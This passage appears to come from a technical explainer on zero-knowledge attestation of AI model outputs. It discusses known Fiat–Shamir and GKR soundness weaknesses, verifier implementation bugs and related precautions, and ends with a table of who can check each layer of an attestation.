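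The prover in this example can't choose the resulting score, and in a large field it would rarely look plausible. But a forged weight commitment wouldn't stand out, because real commitments also look random. A verifier who already has the real commitment from an independent registry would notice the difference. Sable's transcript begins with the whole statement, including digests of the prompt, the reply and the circuit's constants.

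In 2025, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov described a more fundamental problem in *How to Prove False Statements*. They studied a standard protocol based on GKR, a method that verifies a computation one layer at a time, and proved that for every choice of hash function, there is a circuit for which a prover can produce a proof that passes verification even though the statement is false. They also showed that for any circuit and any desired output, someone can construct a second circuit that computes the same function but lets a prover "prove" that output.

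This result shows a limit on what an SMT solver can establish. The second circuit computes the right function, so a functional correctness query about it should return "unsatisfiable". The forgery exploits how the circuit interacts with the protocol's hash function, which isn't part of the query.

Several model provers belong to this family. Solberg lists zkCNN, an early system for image networks, and zkLLM as building on GKR and a related method called sumcheck. Sable uses GKR to prove its lookups, and JSTprove runs on Expander, a GKR prover. ezkl and zkml use Halo2, which relies on Fiat–Shamir but not on GKR.

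The known attack needs a circuit designed for it, and there is no reason to expect one from an ordinary network. Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* calls the result exciting in theory but describes the situations it covers as "still highly contrived" and predicts no practical attacks. For a model attestation, the main precaution is to reject any circuit the company wrote by hand. If an outsider generates the circuit from the published architecture with a public compiler, the company has little opportunity to hide anything in it.

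Recursive proofs deserve extra attention. They prove that a verifier accepted another proof, so their circuits have to compute the protocol's own hash function, which the attack also uses. Sable's planned recursive version would do this with BLAKE3. The argument about ordinary networks would therefore not fully apply to it, although that doesn't make it insecure.

### The program that says yes

A verifier program can accept false statements even if the protocol is sound. With p = 101, for example, the numbers 5 and 106 represent the same field element. If the program doesn't reject numbers of 101 or more, a company could present a proof for a score of 5 as a proof for 106. Sable's verifier checks that every field element is below p, and that every length and shape in the proof matches the protocol.

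Testing can find such mistakes but not rule them out. Song tried 14 kinds of cheating on the FlashProve-Next prototype, and the verifier rejected them all. A second, independently written verifier is a useful safeguard for important attestations, because a forgery would have to pass both.

Practitioners see little help from automatic tools in finding proof-system faults. In the survey by Kolozyan and colleagues, 70% said that tools adequately cover under-constrained circuits, but only 25% said so of Fiat–Shamir bugs and 15% of other proof-system faults. The survey also found that 60% consider proof-system faults hard to find by hand.

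### Who can check each layer

If the company publishes its circuit and code, secret weights prevent outsiders from checking only a few layers directly:

| Layer | Evidence that would support it | Who can check it when the weights are secret |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Every field filled in, with the test set and seed outside the company's control | Anyone, or an auditor if the test set is also secret |
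| Match between the integer model function and the original model | Comparison of both on the same tests | The owner, or an auditor with access to the weights |
| Range of the weights | A separate range proof for each release | Anyone, once the company provides the proof |
| Gadgets | Solver verdicts or kernel-checked proofs with the weights as variables | Anyone, unless the weights are constants in the circuit |
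| Connections between gadgets | Contracts, interval checks and a comparison with the architecture | Anyone, unless the weights are constants in the circuit |
| Solver | Certificates, a second solver and tests on broken gadgets | Anyone with the queries |
| Specifications and theorems | Independent review, and an example that meets all the assumptions | Anyone |
| Extraction and encoding | Recorded versions and a rebuild after every change | Anyone with the source code |
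| Verification key | A key rebuilt from the checked circuit, or a public record of the setup | Anyone, unless the weights are constants in the circuit |
| Proof system, including lookups | A soundness theorem whose conditions hold for this field and this number of lookups | Anyone with the necessary expertise |
| Fiat–Shamir challenges | A hash that covers the whole statement, and a circuit from an independent compiler | Anyone with the source code |
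| Verifier program | A proof that it implements the protocol, or agreement with a second verifier | Anyone with the source code |
| Secrecy of the weights | A zero-knowledge theorem and an audit of the prover | Anyone for the theorem, but only the owner or an auditor for the prover in use |
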